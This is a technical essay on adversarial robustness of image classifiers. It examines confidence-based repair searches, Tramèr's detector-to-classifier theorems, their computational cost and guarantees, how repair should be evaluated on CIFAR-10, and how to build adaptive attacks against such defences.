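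With only two classes, however, this objective also favours whichever class is already ahead, because the sum is lowest when the two classes are equally probable. Hedge Defense starts from a random point and takes steps as large as half the search radius, so some of its corrections may come from jumping back across the decision boundary. Random noise alone undid many of the weaker attacks in the method's tests.

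### What repair costs

With ten classes and 500 steps per class, repairing an image takes 5,000 forward and backward passes, while ordinary classification takes one forward pass. Repairing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 50 million forward and backward passes. Running the ten searches in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation, and the 500 steps of each search must still run one after another.

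| Procedure | Forward and backward passes per image |
|---|---|
| Consistency check by Chen and colleagues | 10 |
| Hedge Defense | 20 |
| Single entropy search, 500 steps | 500 |
| Repair with 10 classes, 500 steps each | 5,000 |
| Repair with 1,000 classes, 500 steps each | 500,000 |

Croce and colleagues timed nine defences that do extra computation for each input, and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long as the model alone. They argue that such slowdowns call the usefulness of these defences into question. Hedge Defense took 46 times as long as the model alone, or about 2.3 times the model's running time per step. At that rate, 5,000 steps would take about 11,500 times as long as the model alone, over 20 times as long as the slowest of the nine.

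A defender can save computation by searching only for the classes with the highest logits, as Gowal and colleagues suggest for attacks. Searching for the top three classes takes 1,500 passes instead of 5,000. But if the attacker has pushed the true class into fourth place or lower, the defender never searches for it.

Another option is to repair only images with confidence below a threshold. For the network of Madry and co-workers, a threshold of 0.90 would send 10% to 13% of correctly classified clean images to the search, reducing the average over all correctly classified clean images to between 500 and 670 passes. However, an attacker could waste the defender's computing time by lowering the confidence of many images, and images misclassified with high confidence would never reach the search.

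The defender can also take fewer steps. Wu, Pan and colleagues found that Hedge Defense got most of its benefit within a few steps. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) take only two in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They use PGD to push an image away from its starting position in CLIP's internal representation, so they don't need a separate search for each class. To avoid altering clean images, they first add random noise and continue only if the representation moves unusually little, which they found typical of attacked images.

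Neither result shows that two or even twenty steps would be enough for the search by Wu and colleagues. Repair depends on comparing the highest probability for each class, and finding those probabilities is harder than moving away from the received image.

### Choosing the search radius

The search radius ξ should be at least η, so that the search can reach the original image even if the attacker used the whole attack radius. Also, η + ξ should be at most δ, so that every point the search might visit is within δ of the original image, where training has made confidence informative.

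Together, these conditions limit the attack radius to half the trained radius. For δ = 8/255, both η and ξ can be at most 4/255, or about 0.016. Wu and colleagues set them both to 0.010 in one experiment and to 0.015 in another, which are within this limit. Tramèr's proof also halves the radius, which Tramèr compares to how an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

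The limit ξ depends only on how far the model's confidence is reliable. The change can be visible because, as Xing and colleagues point out, the defender makes it after receiving the image and has no reason to hide it.

The first condition is often stricter than necessary. In the original one-dimensional example, a search radius of 0.004 already makes A win, with 0.66 against 0.65, although the search stops well short of the clean image. Any point where the true class has a high enough probability will do. This helps with real images, where reaching the original exactly is very hard. If the attacker has moved all 3,072 values by the full η and ξ equals η, the original is at one corner of the search region, and the search can reach it only by moving every value back by the full η in the right direction.

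The second condition can be too lenient, because the trained radius may overstate how far confidence is reliable. In the rejection experiments on Madry and co-workers' network, Wu and colleagues found wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 near these shares of correctly classified images:

| η = ξ | Confident errors within the attacker's reach (η) | Confident errors within reach of attack and search together (η + ξ) |
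|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| 0.015 | 5.4% | 29.7% |

Repair may still work on some of the images in the last column, because the search may be unable to reach the confident error from the attacked image, or the true class may score even higher. But the search enters a region where the model is much less reliable. A defender should therefore measure the distance within which confident errors stay rare and use it in place of δ. If 2.2% is acceptable and 14.7% is not, that distance is between 0.010 and 0.020 for this network, so η and ξ should each be between 0.005 and 0.010.

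To choose ξ, the defender can try several values on held-out images and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, separately for clean and attacked images. If ξ is too small, the search for the true class often stops at the edge of its region while the probability is still rising. Few answers then change in either direction, and robust accuracy stays close to that of the base model. With a radius of 0.002 in the one-dimensional example, A reaches only 0.55 and B reaches 0.60, so the answer remains B, which is wrong.

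If the search radius ξ is too large, the search turns more correct predictions into wrong ones, even on clean images. Suppose that in the example, the probability of B reaches 0.99 at 0.030. A search of radius 0.030 from the clean image at 0 then finds 0.97 for A and 0.99 for B, so it returns B even though the image wasn't attacked. Near-ties between classes with probabilities close to 1 are another sign that the radius is too large.

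Wu, Pan and colleagues tested Hedge Defense with different search and attack radii. Against an attack at 8/255, every search radius they report between 4/255 and 32/255 improved accuracy. When they fixed the search radius at 8/255 and increased the attack radius, the number of right answers that became wrong hardly changed, so they attribute this harm mainly to the search radius. The wide range of useful search radii is encouraging, but the attack in this test did not take the search into account. An attacker who did could exploit confident errors that a larger radius allows the search to reach.

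A search can also give poor results at any radius because it misses the right point. For each of 1,000 images, Wu and colleagues made nine attacked versions, one per wrong class, and ran all ten searches on each version. With η = ξ = 0.010, at least one end point always had the correct label. At 0.015, none did for 29 of the 9,000 attacked images, even though the original image was always within the search radius and the model classifies it correctly. Unless the model's confidence on the original image is below one half, the search must have missed a better point.

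The defender can test the search on held-out images. If λ is 0 and ξ is at least η, the search for the true class should find an input that gives that class at least as high a probability as the clean image does. If it doesn't, the search needs more steps, a different step size or more starting points, and a larger ξ would only make it harder.

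## When repair is guaranteed to work and to keep clean accuracy

A repair search can correct a wrong answer, but it can also make a right answer wrong. Wu and colleagues prove (Proposition 3) that repair returns the right class when the model's confidence is well behaved around the clean image and the search finds the best point in its region. Tramèr later proved a similar theorem that starts from any rejection rule. A defender can use these proofs to count how many held-out images have a guarantee. For the network of Madry and co-workers, fewer images have a guarantee than the network classifies correctly under attack without repair.

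### The proof for an attacked image

Take a clean image x of class y, which an attacker moves by at most η to x′. The defender searches within ξ of x′ for the point with the highest confidence, without a distance penalty, and returns the model's class there. The answer is y if four conditions hold:

- At x, the model gives the true class y a probability of at least p.
- No wrong class reaches p anywhere within δ of x.
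- The search radius ξ is at least η.
- The sum ξ + η is at most δ.

The proof follows the search from x′ to its end point z.

1. The clean image x is within η of x′, and ξ is at least η, so the search region contains x. The model's confidence at x is at least p. Since z is the most confident point in the region, its confidence is at least p too.
2. The point z is within ξ of x′, and x′ is within η of x. By the triangle inequality, z is within ξ + η of x, and therefore within δ.
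3. If the model predicted a wrong class at z, that class would have a probability of at least p within δ of x. No wrong class does, so the model predicts y.

The same argument covers the nearest confident neighbour, because every point the search can reach with confidence of at least p has class y, and x is one such point. A distance penalty makes the guarantee harder to get. The clean image's score is then only guaranteed to be at least p − λη, so confidence in every wrong class has to stay below p − λη instead of p. With λ = 10, η = 0.015 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.75.

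In a set of images, let u be the share whose true class gets a probability below p, and let q be the share that have a point within δ that the model confidently assigns to a wrong class. Repair by exact search then has a robust error of at most u + q. Separation limits only q. Wu and colleagues describe a model that is certain of the right label on its training images and gives every class the same probability everywhere else. Its q is close to zero, but u is close to 1 on new images, so the bound allows an error rate near 100%.

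Wu and colleagues also write that exact repair fails only if the model has a confident but wrong prediction nearby. But failure also depends on the model's confidence on the clean image. If that confidence is 0.5, the search can select a wrong class with only slightly higher confidence, such as 0.6, which few people would call confident.

The search doesn't use p, so the defender can choose a different p for each image. The best choice is the probability of the true class on the clean image. For example, if the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.70 on a clean image of a half-hidden horse, that image has a guarantee if no wrong class reaches 0.70 within δ. To check a held-out image, the defender compares the probability of the true class on the clean image with the highest probability of any wrong class within ξ + η. The guarantee holds if the first is higher.

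The highest wrong probability has to be estimated with an attack, so the resulting count of protected images is only an upper limit. The check also requires the clean image and its label, so the defender can't run it on inputs received in deployment.

### Why the guarantee stops at half the radius

Because ξ is at least η and ξ + η is at most δ, η can be at most δ/2. A better search could not raise this limit, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose a photograph of a horse and a photograph of a deer are 0.031 apart, and the model is confidently right on both. Suppose also that the model is not confident in a wrong class anywhere within δ = 0.030 of either. An attacker with η = 0.0155, slightly more than half of δ, can move both photographs to the point halfway between them. The two attacked images are then identical, so any class the defender returns is wrong for at least one of the originals.

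The δ in this argument is the radius within which confident errors are absent, which can be much smaller than the trained radius.

### Which clean images can change class

For a clean image, η is zero, so the search starts from x. The image keeps its correct label if the true class has a probability of at least p at x and no wrong class reaches p within ξ of x. Because the search region includes x, the point it selects has a confidence of at least p, and only the true class can reach p in that region. The model's behaviour between ξ and δ doesn't matter because the search stays within ξ of x.

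Repair changes the label of a correctly classified image exactly when some wrong class reaches a higher probability within ξ of the image than the true class does. This can happen when the model is already unsure about the clean image. In an early experiment that used the Carlini–Wagner attack as the search, Wu and colleagues found a photograph of an automobile that the model classified correctly with about 50% confidence. Repair changed the label to "ship". An attack on the same photograph also changed the label to "ship", and repair changed the attacked copy back to "automobile". Repair likewise mislabeled a clean photograph of an airplane, which the model had classified correctly with about 60% confidence, and corrected the attacked copy.

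It can also happen to a confident image close to a confident error, as in the one-dimensional example with a search radius of 0.030.

Of the images that the network of Madry and co-workers classifies correctly, 89.6% have a confidence of at least 0.9, and Wu and colleagues found a confident wrong point within 0.015 of 5.4%. At ξ = 0.015 and p = 0.9, the clean guarantee therefore covers between 84.2% and 89.6% of these images, depending on how many of the 5.4% also have a confidence below 0.9. It doesn't cover the remaining 10% or more, so repair might get them wrong. Most of them probably keep their labels, because the search also raises the probability of the true class, but this isn't proven.

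### What changes when the search is inexact

Both guarantees assume that the search finds the most confident point in its region. PGD can miss that point, so neither guarantee covers a defence that searches with PGD.

The proof shows that on an image that meets all four conditions, no wrong class reaches a confidence of p anywhere in the search region. If PGD finds any point with a confidence of at least p, the class there is therefore right, even if another point has higher confidence. An inexact search can return a wrong class only when the search for the true class ends below p. A defender could save time by stopping as soon as one class reaches p. If none does, either the search missed the clean image or the conditions don't hold, and rejecting the input would be reasonable.

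If the guarantee doesn't cover an image, the point that repair selects may belong to the wrong class even when its confidence is above p, and the defender can't tell when this has happened.

Wu and colleagues show that repair does not need an exact search. Gradient steps may end at any local peak in the region, as long as every peak for the true class is higher than every peak for a wrong class. This condition is plausible for a well-separated model, but nobody can confirm it by listing every peak in a 3,072-dimensional region. All ten searches failed on 29 attacked images, which shows that PGD does miss points that matter for repair.

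### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's Theorem 4 uses any detector, meaning a classifier that can also reject inputs, in place of confidence. The theorem gives a classifier that never rejects. Its clean error is no higher than the detector's clean error, which counts rejections as errors, and its robust error at radius r/2 is no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at radius r.

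The classifier returns the detector's answer if there is one. Otherwise it looks for any accepted point within r/2 of the input and returns that point's class, or a random class if it finds none.

If the detector is robust at radius r on an image x, it classifies x correctly, and for any input within distance r of x it either gives the right class or rejects. An attacker moves x by at most r/2 and submits the result, x′.

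1. If the detector accepts x′, its answer is right, because x′ is within r of x.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the search region still contains x, which the detector accepts. The search therefore finds at least one accepted point.
3. Whichever accepted point it finds is within r/2 of x′, and so within r of x. The detector's answer there is right.

The classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector was already not robust. It never chooses randomly on the other images, so a defender can replace the random choice with the base model's answer without affecting the proof.

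When the detector is a confidence threshold p, this theorem is nearly the same as Proposition 3. The detector is robust on x at radius r exactly when the true class has probability at least p at x and no wrong prediction reaches p within r. If p is above one half, these are Wu and colleagues' conditions with δ = r and η = ξ = r/2. The share of images that Proposition 3 covers is therefore one minus the threshold's robust error with detection at δ. Anyone who evaluates a rejection rule should already have this figure.

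Both proofs work for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. They don't work for patch attacks, in which the attacker may replace one block of pixels. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image add up to a change that only a patch covering the whole image could make, which violates the inequality. Tramèr leaves this case open.

### Detecting and correcting errors in a message

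Tramèr compares the construction to an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender transmits one bit by repeating it five times, so the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. If noise flips one to four bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. If noise flips at most two, the receiver can also recover the original by choosing the nearer valid message, so 01100 becomes 00000. After three flips, 00000 might arrive as 01101. The receiver still detects an error but wrongly corrects the message to 11111.

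In the analogy with error-correcting codes, clean images correspond to valid messages, attacked images correspond to noisy ones, and ℓ∞ distance replaces the number of flipped bits. Detection works as long as noise cannot turn one valid message into another. Correction also requires the noisy message to stay closer to its original than to any other valid message, which halves the number of errors allowed.

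The receiver of a message can compare it with a list of all valid messages, but a defender has no list of natural images, only a detector that accepts or rejects any given point. For a deep network, finding a point that the detector accepts means solving an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution, which is why Tramèr calls the classifier inefficient. The classifier uses the detector as it is, so it needs no extra training data. Any limit on classifiers that comes from a shortage of data therefore also applies to detectors at twice the radius, but a limit that comes from a shortage of computing power may not.

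Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, avoid the slow search by using a weaker definition of mitigation, under which a defence may return its own answer or flag the input as suspicious. To turn a detector into such a defence, the defender returns the model's answer together with the detector's flag. To turn such a defence into a detector, the defender flags an input when the defence's answer differs from the model's. Neither conversion has to produce a correct answer for a flagged input, which is the step that makes Tramèr's classifier slow.

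Gluch and Goldwasser's conversion from mitigation to detection suggests a cautious way to use repair, in which the defender runs it on every input and rejects the input if repair's answer differs from the base model's. If repair would have changed a clean image's correct class to a wrong one, the image is rejected instead. An attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only by making the base model and the repair search agree on the same wrong class. But the defender loses the main benefit of repair, since every attacked image that the search would have corrected is now rejected. The conversion also requires each input to have a single right answer. For tasks with many right answers, such as generating text, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a case where mitigation is possible but detection is not, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions.

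### Clean accuracy in the two directions

The construction in Theorem 4 cannot lower clean accuracy, because the classifier copies the detector's answer whenever there is one and searches only when the detector rejects the input. Rejections of clean inputs already counted as errors, so accuracy rises if the search turns any of them into right answers and otherwise stays the same.

Theorem 4 guarantees only that repair won't lower clean accuracy below the detector's, and accuracy can still be lower than the base model's. Suppose the base model correctly classifies 1,000 clean images and the detector's threshold rejects 100 of them. The detector's clean accuracy on these images is 90%, and accuracy after repairing the rejected ones is between 90% and 100%. The base model alone has 100%, so a defender who had no rejection rule before could lose up to ten percentage points on these images, though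 repair might also correct some low-confidence mistakes elsewhere in the test set.

In the other direction, Tramèr's Theorem 5 turns a classifier that is robust at radius r/2 into a detector that is robust at attack radius r. The detector is the stability check that Laidlaw and Feizi tried, with a radius of r/2.

If an attacker moves an image by up to r and gets a wrong label accepted, the classifier must also be wrong at the midpoint between the original and altered images, which is at most r/2 from the original. Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, but this step requires a midpoint, which exists under the ℓ∞ and Euclidean distances as long as colour values can vary continuously.

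This time clean accuracy falls, because the detector accepts a clean image with the right label only if the classifier gives the right label everywhere within r/2. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at r/2. For example, an exact stability check with a radius of 8/255 would turn the first entry on RobustBench into a detector for attacks up to 16/255, but would cut its clean accuracy from 93.68% to 73.71% or less.

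Chen and colleagues generalise Theorem 5 to other check radii for two-class problems. If the check has radius s and a rejection counts as an error for changes up to αr, the detector's error against attacks up to r is at most the base classifier's robust error at αr + s or at r − s, whichever is larger. Setting α to 0 and s to r/2 gives Theorem 5.

A smaller check can be better if the base classifier is robust enough. Suppose the classifier is right on every clean image and every image is at least 3r/4 from a decision boundary. With s = r/4, the detector gives the right answer for all changes up to r/2, and beyond that it either answers correctly or rejects. With s = r/2, the right answer is guaranteed only up to r/4. Chen and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, because for every α there are simple data distributions on which no rejection rule does better.

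Results for certified classifiers and detectors suggest that the factor of two is about right in practice. A certified classifier comes with a method for proving that its label stays the same for every change up to a given size. A detector can reject whenever the proof fails, though this also rejects some safe images. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector from a different group. The classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the detector has 37% at 8/255. When both radii are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255. A stronger attack cannot lower any of these numbers, so they are better evidence than results under attack.

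*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines Tramèr's stability check with transduction, in which the learner has the unlabelled test images, possibly already attacked, before it chooses a model. The check accepts an image only if the model's label is constant within a third of the attack radius around it. The proof assumes that the label is also constant within that distance of the point one third of the way from the clean image to the attacked one. If the check accepts the attacked image, the two regions of constant label touch, so the accepted label matches the label near the clean image.

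With this combination, the number of training images needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, while the known bound for rejection alone grows exponentially. However, the learner doesn't have the clean image, so it cannot locate the point in between. It must instead look for a model that is stable over a larger region, and such a model may not exist. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting rejections of attacked images as successes. It suits a defender who can fit a model to each batch of test images, rather than one who adds a search to a fixed network.

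### Repairing every input or only the rejected ones

Wu and colleagues' most confident neighbour search moves every input, while Tramèr's classifier searches only when the detector rejects. With a confidence threshold as the detector and r = δ, both give the right class on every image that meets the four conditions. They differ on inputs that the base model already classifies with a confidence of at least p:

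| Received image | Repair every input | Repair only rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right class, confidence at least p | May become wrong | Stays right |
| Wrong class, confidence at least p | May become right | Stays wrong |
| Confidence below p | Search decides | Search decides |

When η and ξ are equal, the two kinds of confident input in the table involve the same clean images. If a clean image has a confident wrong point within 0.015, an attacker can submit that point, and a defender who repairs only rejected inputs will accept it. A defender who repairs every input might correct it, but risks moving the clean image to the same wrong point when there is no attack. This affects about 5.4% of the images that the network of Madry and co-workers classifies correctly.

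The choice depends on how often attacks occur. If nearly all inputs are ordinary photographs, repairing only the rejected ones seems better because it leaves about nine out of ten correct answers unchanged and requires far fewer searches. If most inputs come from an attacker who knows the threshold, leaving confident answers unrepaired is certain to lose those 5.4%.

### How many images the guarantee covers

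The published rejection figures for the network of Madry and co-workers give an estimate of the coverage of Proposition 3. With p = 0.9, δ = 0.030 and η = ξ = 0.015, about 90% of the correctly classified clean images are confident enough. The attack at 0.030 found a confident wrong point for 29.7% of all correctly classified clean images, which leaves 70.3%. The guarantee therefore covers between about 60% of them, if no image fails both tests, and 70.3%, if every image with low confidence also has a confident wrong point nearby.

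The true figure is probably towards the upper end of this range, because images the model is unsure about are also easy to attack. But if the attack missed any points where the model is confident and wrong, the whole range would be lower.

Without any repair, the base model withstands the attack at 0.015 on 86% of the same kind of images. Other settings give the same result:

| η = ξ | p | Confidently right when clean | No confident wrong point found within η + ξ | Covered by the guarantee | Base model withstands the attack |
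|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 86.7% | 97.8% | 84.5–86.7% | at least 89% |
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 75.3–85.3% | 89% |
| 0.015 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 70.3% | 60.3–70.3% | 86% |
| 0.015 | 0.99 | 76.5% | 84.0% | 60.5–76.5% | 86% |

At 0.015, the guarantee falls short mainly because it requires the network to behave well out to twice the attack radius, where this network is much less reliable. At 0.005, confident errors are rare, and the guarantee is limited by the 13.3% of clean images with confidence below 0.9. Choosing p separately for each image would raise the coverage, but Wu and colleagues don't report the paired probabilities needed to calculate by how much.

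The guarantee could still be useful if it covered the images that the base model fails on. At η = 0.015, the base model fails on 14% of images. About 5.4% of all images have a point within 0.015 that the model misclassifies with high confidence, so they cannot meet the guarantee's conditions. That leaves at most 8.6% that repair is guaranteed to correct. The guarantee also does not cover at least 15.7% of images that the base model is robust on, and repair might get some of those wrong.

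A different rejection rule would give a better guarantee. By Theorem 5, an exact stability check with a radius of 0.015 turns the base model into a detector whose robust error at 0.030 is at most 14%. By Theorem 4, repairing the images that this detector rejects gives a classifier whose robust error at 0.015 is also at most 14%. The resulting guarantee of 86% robust accuracy only matches what the base model achieved alone, and the check and the repair each require a search that nobody knows how to carry out exactly.

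The guarantee alone therefore does not show that repair makes this network more robust. Proposition 3 is only a sufficient condition, so an image that fails it may still be classified correctly after repair, provided the true class reaches a higher probability than any other class within the search region. Whether repair helps depends largely on how often this happens among the 30% to 40% of images the guarantee does not cover.

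## Measuring repair on attacks that fool the base model

For images without a guarantee, a defender can only find out whether repair helps by running it on attacked images and counting the answers that change. It matters whether the attack has already changed the base model's label. If it has, the answer is wrong and repair can only gain. If the attack has only lowered the model's confidence, the answer is still right and repair can only lose. For N inputs,

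accuracy after repair = accuracy before repair + (corrected − broken) / N

Here "corrected" is the number of wrong answers that repair makes right, and "broken" is the number of right answers that it makes wrong.

A repair method can correct most of the images that fooled the base model and still lower overall accuracy. Wu, Pan and colleagues tested a simpler method related to Hedge Defense, which alters each input to lower the probability of whichever class the model predicts. It corrected 1,928 of the 2,908 attacked images that had fooled a robust network, or 66%. But it also caused the network to misclassify 2,551 of the 5,584 attacked images it had classified correctly, so accuracy on all 8,492 images fell from 65.8% to 58.4%.

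Repair can misclassify an attacked image that the base model still classifies correctly, because the repair search may push the image further toward the wrong class. Suppose an attack on an image of a horse lowers the model's confidence in "horse" from 0.93 to 0.60 and raises its confidence in "deer" to 0.35. The base model still answers "horse". If the search for horse then reaches a confidence of 0.90 and the search for deer reaches 0.92, repair returns "deer".

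A test must therefore use altered versions even of the images on which the attack fails to fool the base network. Croce and colleagues found that this had not been done for a defence that adds a differential-equation layer to a robust network. Its developers ran AutoAttack against the base network and passed the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no successful change, so most of these inputs were unaltered. On 1,000 images, this procedure gives the defence an accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the base network. Croce and colleagues then altered every image as strongly as they could and tested the defence on all the results, including those that had not fooled the base network. The defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%, which is 1.7 percentage points below the base network instead of 7.0 above it.

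### The experiment on 9,000 attacked images

Wu and colleagues tested repair on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Madry and colleagues' network classifies correctly. They attacked each image nine times, once per wrong class, with 1,000 steps of PGD, and then repaired each of the 9,000 results with ten 500-step searches.

| | η = ξ = 0.010 | η = ξ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that changed the label | 352 | 469 |
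| Corrected by repair | 94 (26.7%) | 114 (24.3%) |
| Attacks that left the label right | 8,648 | 8,531 |
| Broken by repair | 27 (0.31%) | 20 (0.23%) |
| Accuracy before repair | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy after repair | 96.8% | 95.8% |

Wu and colleagues summarise this in their conference slides as correcting 20–25% of the targeted adversarial examples that fool the base model. After subtracting the correct answers that it makes wrong, repair reduces errors by 19% at 0.010 and 20% at 0.015.

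The low rate of broken answers matters because at 0.010 there are about 25 surviving answers for each wrong one. If repair had broken 1.1% of the surviving answers instead of 0.31%, the losses would have cancelled the whole gain. At 0.015, the break-even rate is 1.3%.

Repair gains slightly more at the larger radius, mainly because there are more errors to correct. I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the drop from 27 broken answers to 20, which is small enough to be chance. The nine attacked versions of each image also probably tend to fail together, so the 9,000 inputs carry less information than 9,000 separate photographs would.

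The correction rate also depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes an image. Wu, Pan and colleagues point out that some attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label, and others stop at their first success. Both leave the image just across the boundary, where almost any further change can bring it back. For example, the FAB attack, which minimises the change, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.04%, and random noise alone restored it to 84.37%. The PGD attack in the repair experiment kept raising the wrong class's probability for 1,000 steps, so correcting a quarter of its successes is better evidence that the repair works than correcting most of FAB's.

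### Counting two answers

Wu and colleagues report much higher headline figures, 99.44% for a radius of 0.010 and 98.94% for 0.015. They count repair as successful if either of the two most confident end points has the true label. By this standard, repair fails on 50 of the 9,000 inputs at 0.010 and on 95 at 0.015.

With a single answer, repair fails on 285 inputs at 0.010 and 375 at 0.015. The true label comes second in 235 of the 285 failures and 280 of the 375. The search for the true class usually finds a fairly confident point, but the search for a wrong class often finds a more confident one.

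Comparing 99.44% with the base model's 96.1% would be misleading, because the 96.1% counts only the base model's top prediction. An attack that pushes an image towards one wrong class may well leave the true class in second place. The base model's two most probable classes would then include the true class without any search. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so it is unknown how much the search contributed to the 99.44%.

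Two labels are still useful if a person can look at the picture and pick one, or if a slower classifier only has to tell those two classes apart. They may also be enough when both classes require the same response. For example, a car has to brake for either a cat or a dog. But the defender doesn't know which answers are wrong, so the person or slower classifier has to choose between two labels for every input, including the 8,715 that repair already gets right at 0.010. Showing the second label only when the two confidences are close would save most of that work, but some wrong answers would then be returned without a second label. The 96.8% still applies to a program that must act on a single class.

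### Accuracy under the worst of nine attacks

An accuracy of 96.8% over 9,000 inputs measures performance against an attacker who picks the target class at random instead of trying all nine. Standard evaluations are stricter. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, counts an image as a failure for the classifier if any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds on it.

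Suppose five of nine attacks on a photograph of a horse fool the base model, and repair corrects four of those five. Accuracy over the nine attacked images rises from 44% to 89%, but the attacker can submit the image that repair failed to correct, so the photograph is as vulnerable as before.

Hedge Defense, a method from Wu, Pan and colleagues, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66% on the most robust network they tested. When they counted an image as misclassified if any of nine attacks succeeded, accuracy rose only from 66.15% to 68.61%. The gain shrank from 6.5 points to 2.5 because different attacks succeeded against the defence on different images.

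The results of Wu and colleagues' repair experiment give only a range for accuracy per image. At 0.010, the 285 wrong answers could come from as few as 32 images or as many as 285, so that accuracy is between 71.5% and 96.8%.

Their rejection experiment narrows the range, since the base model failed there on 11% of a separate sample of images at 0.010 and on 14% at 0.015. If the same shares hold here, then at 0.010 about 110 images had at least one wrong answer before repair, and the 27 broken answers can add at most 27 more images.

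| η = ξ | Accuracy per image without repair | Accuracy per image with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | about 89% | about 86% to 97% |
| 0.015 | about 86% | about 84% to 96% |

So repair may have made the classifier considerably more robust or slightly less robust. Counting the images for which all nine answers were right would have shown which, without any new attacks.

### The 2017 test on unaltered images

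The 2018 paper has no results for repair on clean images, and its appendix deals only with separation. The first version, from 2017, has such results for 150 images that the base model classifies correctly. In that version, Wu and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the images, with a limit of 8/255, and used a faster, weaker form of it to repair them.

The attack fooled the base model on 56 of the 150 images. Wu and colleagues report that repair reduced its success rate from 37.33% to 1.33%, or two images. These were the automobile and the airplane. Repair gave both clean images the wrong label, "ship", and both attacked images the correct one. They count as successful attacks because the 2017 test counted any change of label as a success, even a change to the correct label. A third image, of a cat, got the same wrong label with and without the attack, so it counts as robust.

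Repair corrected the predictions for 55 of the 56 attacked images that had fooled the base model, but it also changed the predictions for 3 of the 150 clean images from right to wrong.

The 98% correction rate is probably so much higher than the later 24–27% because this attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The paper also reports that the other 94 images stayed robust, but they may have been an easy test, since an attack of this kind has no obvious image to submit when it fails.

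Losing 3 of 150 clean images is a rate of 2%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%. The rate may be lower at 0.010, because the 2017 attacks could change an image about three times as much and the searches presumably covered a similar distance.

Whether repair is worth using depends heavily on this number. At 0.010, repair gains 0.74 percentage points on attacked inputs. If repair loses 2% of correctly classified clean images, at least 73% of inputs must be attacked before it raises overall accuracy. If it loses only 0.3%, about the rate for attacked images that survive the attack, at least 29% must be attacked. Both figures assume that the attacker picks target classes at random and that repair doesn't correct any of the base model's ordinary mistakes.

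### A template for reporting repair

Four counts describe what repair does to a set of inputs:

- corrected: the base model is wrong and repair is right
- still wrong: both are wrong, even if repair changes one wrong class to another
- kept: both are right
- broken: the base model is right and repair is wrong

An evaluation should report these outcomes separately for clean and attacked inputs, because repair can break the prediction on a clean image and correct the prediction on an attacked version of the same image, as it did for the automobile. The published results fill in part of the table. Its clean rows include only images that the base model classifies correctly, so none could be counted as corrected or still wrong.

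| Test | Corrected | Still wrong | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, attacked, 0.010 | 94 | 258 | 8,621 | 27 |
| 2018, attacked, 0.015 | 114 | 355 | 8,511 | 20 |
| 2018, clean | 0 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| 2017, attacked, 8/255 | 55 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| 2017, clean | 0 | 0 | 147 | 3 |
| 2018, attacked through the search | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Comparing accuracy before and after repair gives only the net change, not how many wrong answers the repair corrected and how many right ones it broke. Wu, Pan and colleagues report that Hedge Defense raised one network's clean accuracy from 87.11% to 87.43% and lowered another's from 84.92% to 83.99%. On 10,000 test images, the first change could mean that the method corrected 32 answers and broke none, or that it corrected 500 and broke 468. A defender who cares about predictable behaviour would want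 both counts.

A full evaluation should also include every test image, even the roughly 13% that this base model misclassifies without an attack. If repair corrects none of those, its gains over the whole test set shrink to about 0.65 points at 0.010 and 0.91 at 0.015. If it corrects some, the gains could be larger, and the clean rows would show improvements as well as losses. For attacked inputs, the evaluation should also report how many images repair classifies correctly under every attack.

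The last row of the table is empty because Wu and colleagues aimed all their attacks at the base model and then ran the repair search on the results. In the 2017 version, they note that the search has no usable gradient, so an attacker must either transfer attacks from the base model, as they did, or approximate the search. The 1,000-step attack looks for high confidence in the wrong class, which makes repair harder. But the point where "deer" is most probable may not be the point where the search is worst at recovering "horse". An attacker who looked for that second point could turn some of the 8,621 kept answers into broken ones.

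## Attacking the whole procedure, search included

To build an adaptive attack, an evaluator writes down the conditions under which the complete procedure gives a wrong answer, then looks within η of the clean image for an input that meets them. Against a rejection rule, the input must get a wrong label and pass the rule. Against repair, the search that starts from the input must end at one with a wrong label, whatever label the original input gets.

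### What the attacker should maximise

The usual PGD attack raises the loss on the true class, which can lead away from the inputs that get past a threshold. Suppose an attacker can reach two points near an image of a horse:

| | Horse | Deer | Dog | Loss on "horse" | With a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.6 | Rejected |
| Second point | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 2.5 | Accepted as "deer" |

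An attack that maximises the true-class loss selects the first point, which the defender rejects. The evaluator should instead maximise log F(x′)ⱼ separately for each wrong class j and keep the result with the highest confidence.

If the defence makes several checks, Chen and colleagues maximise the sum of the logarithms of the quantities that must be high. For example, the rectified confidence of Pang and colleagues multiplies the confidence by a learned correction A(x), so the attack maximises log A(x′) + log F(x′)ⱼ. A quantity close to zero has a very negative logarithm, so the attack cannot maximise the sum while leaving either quantity near zero.

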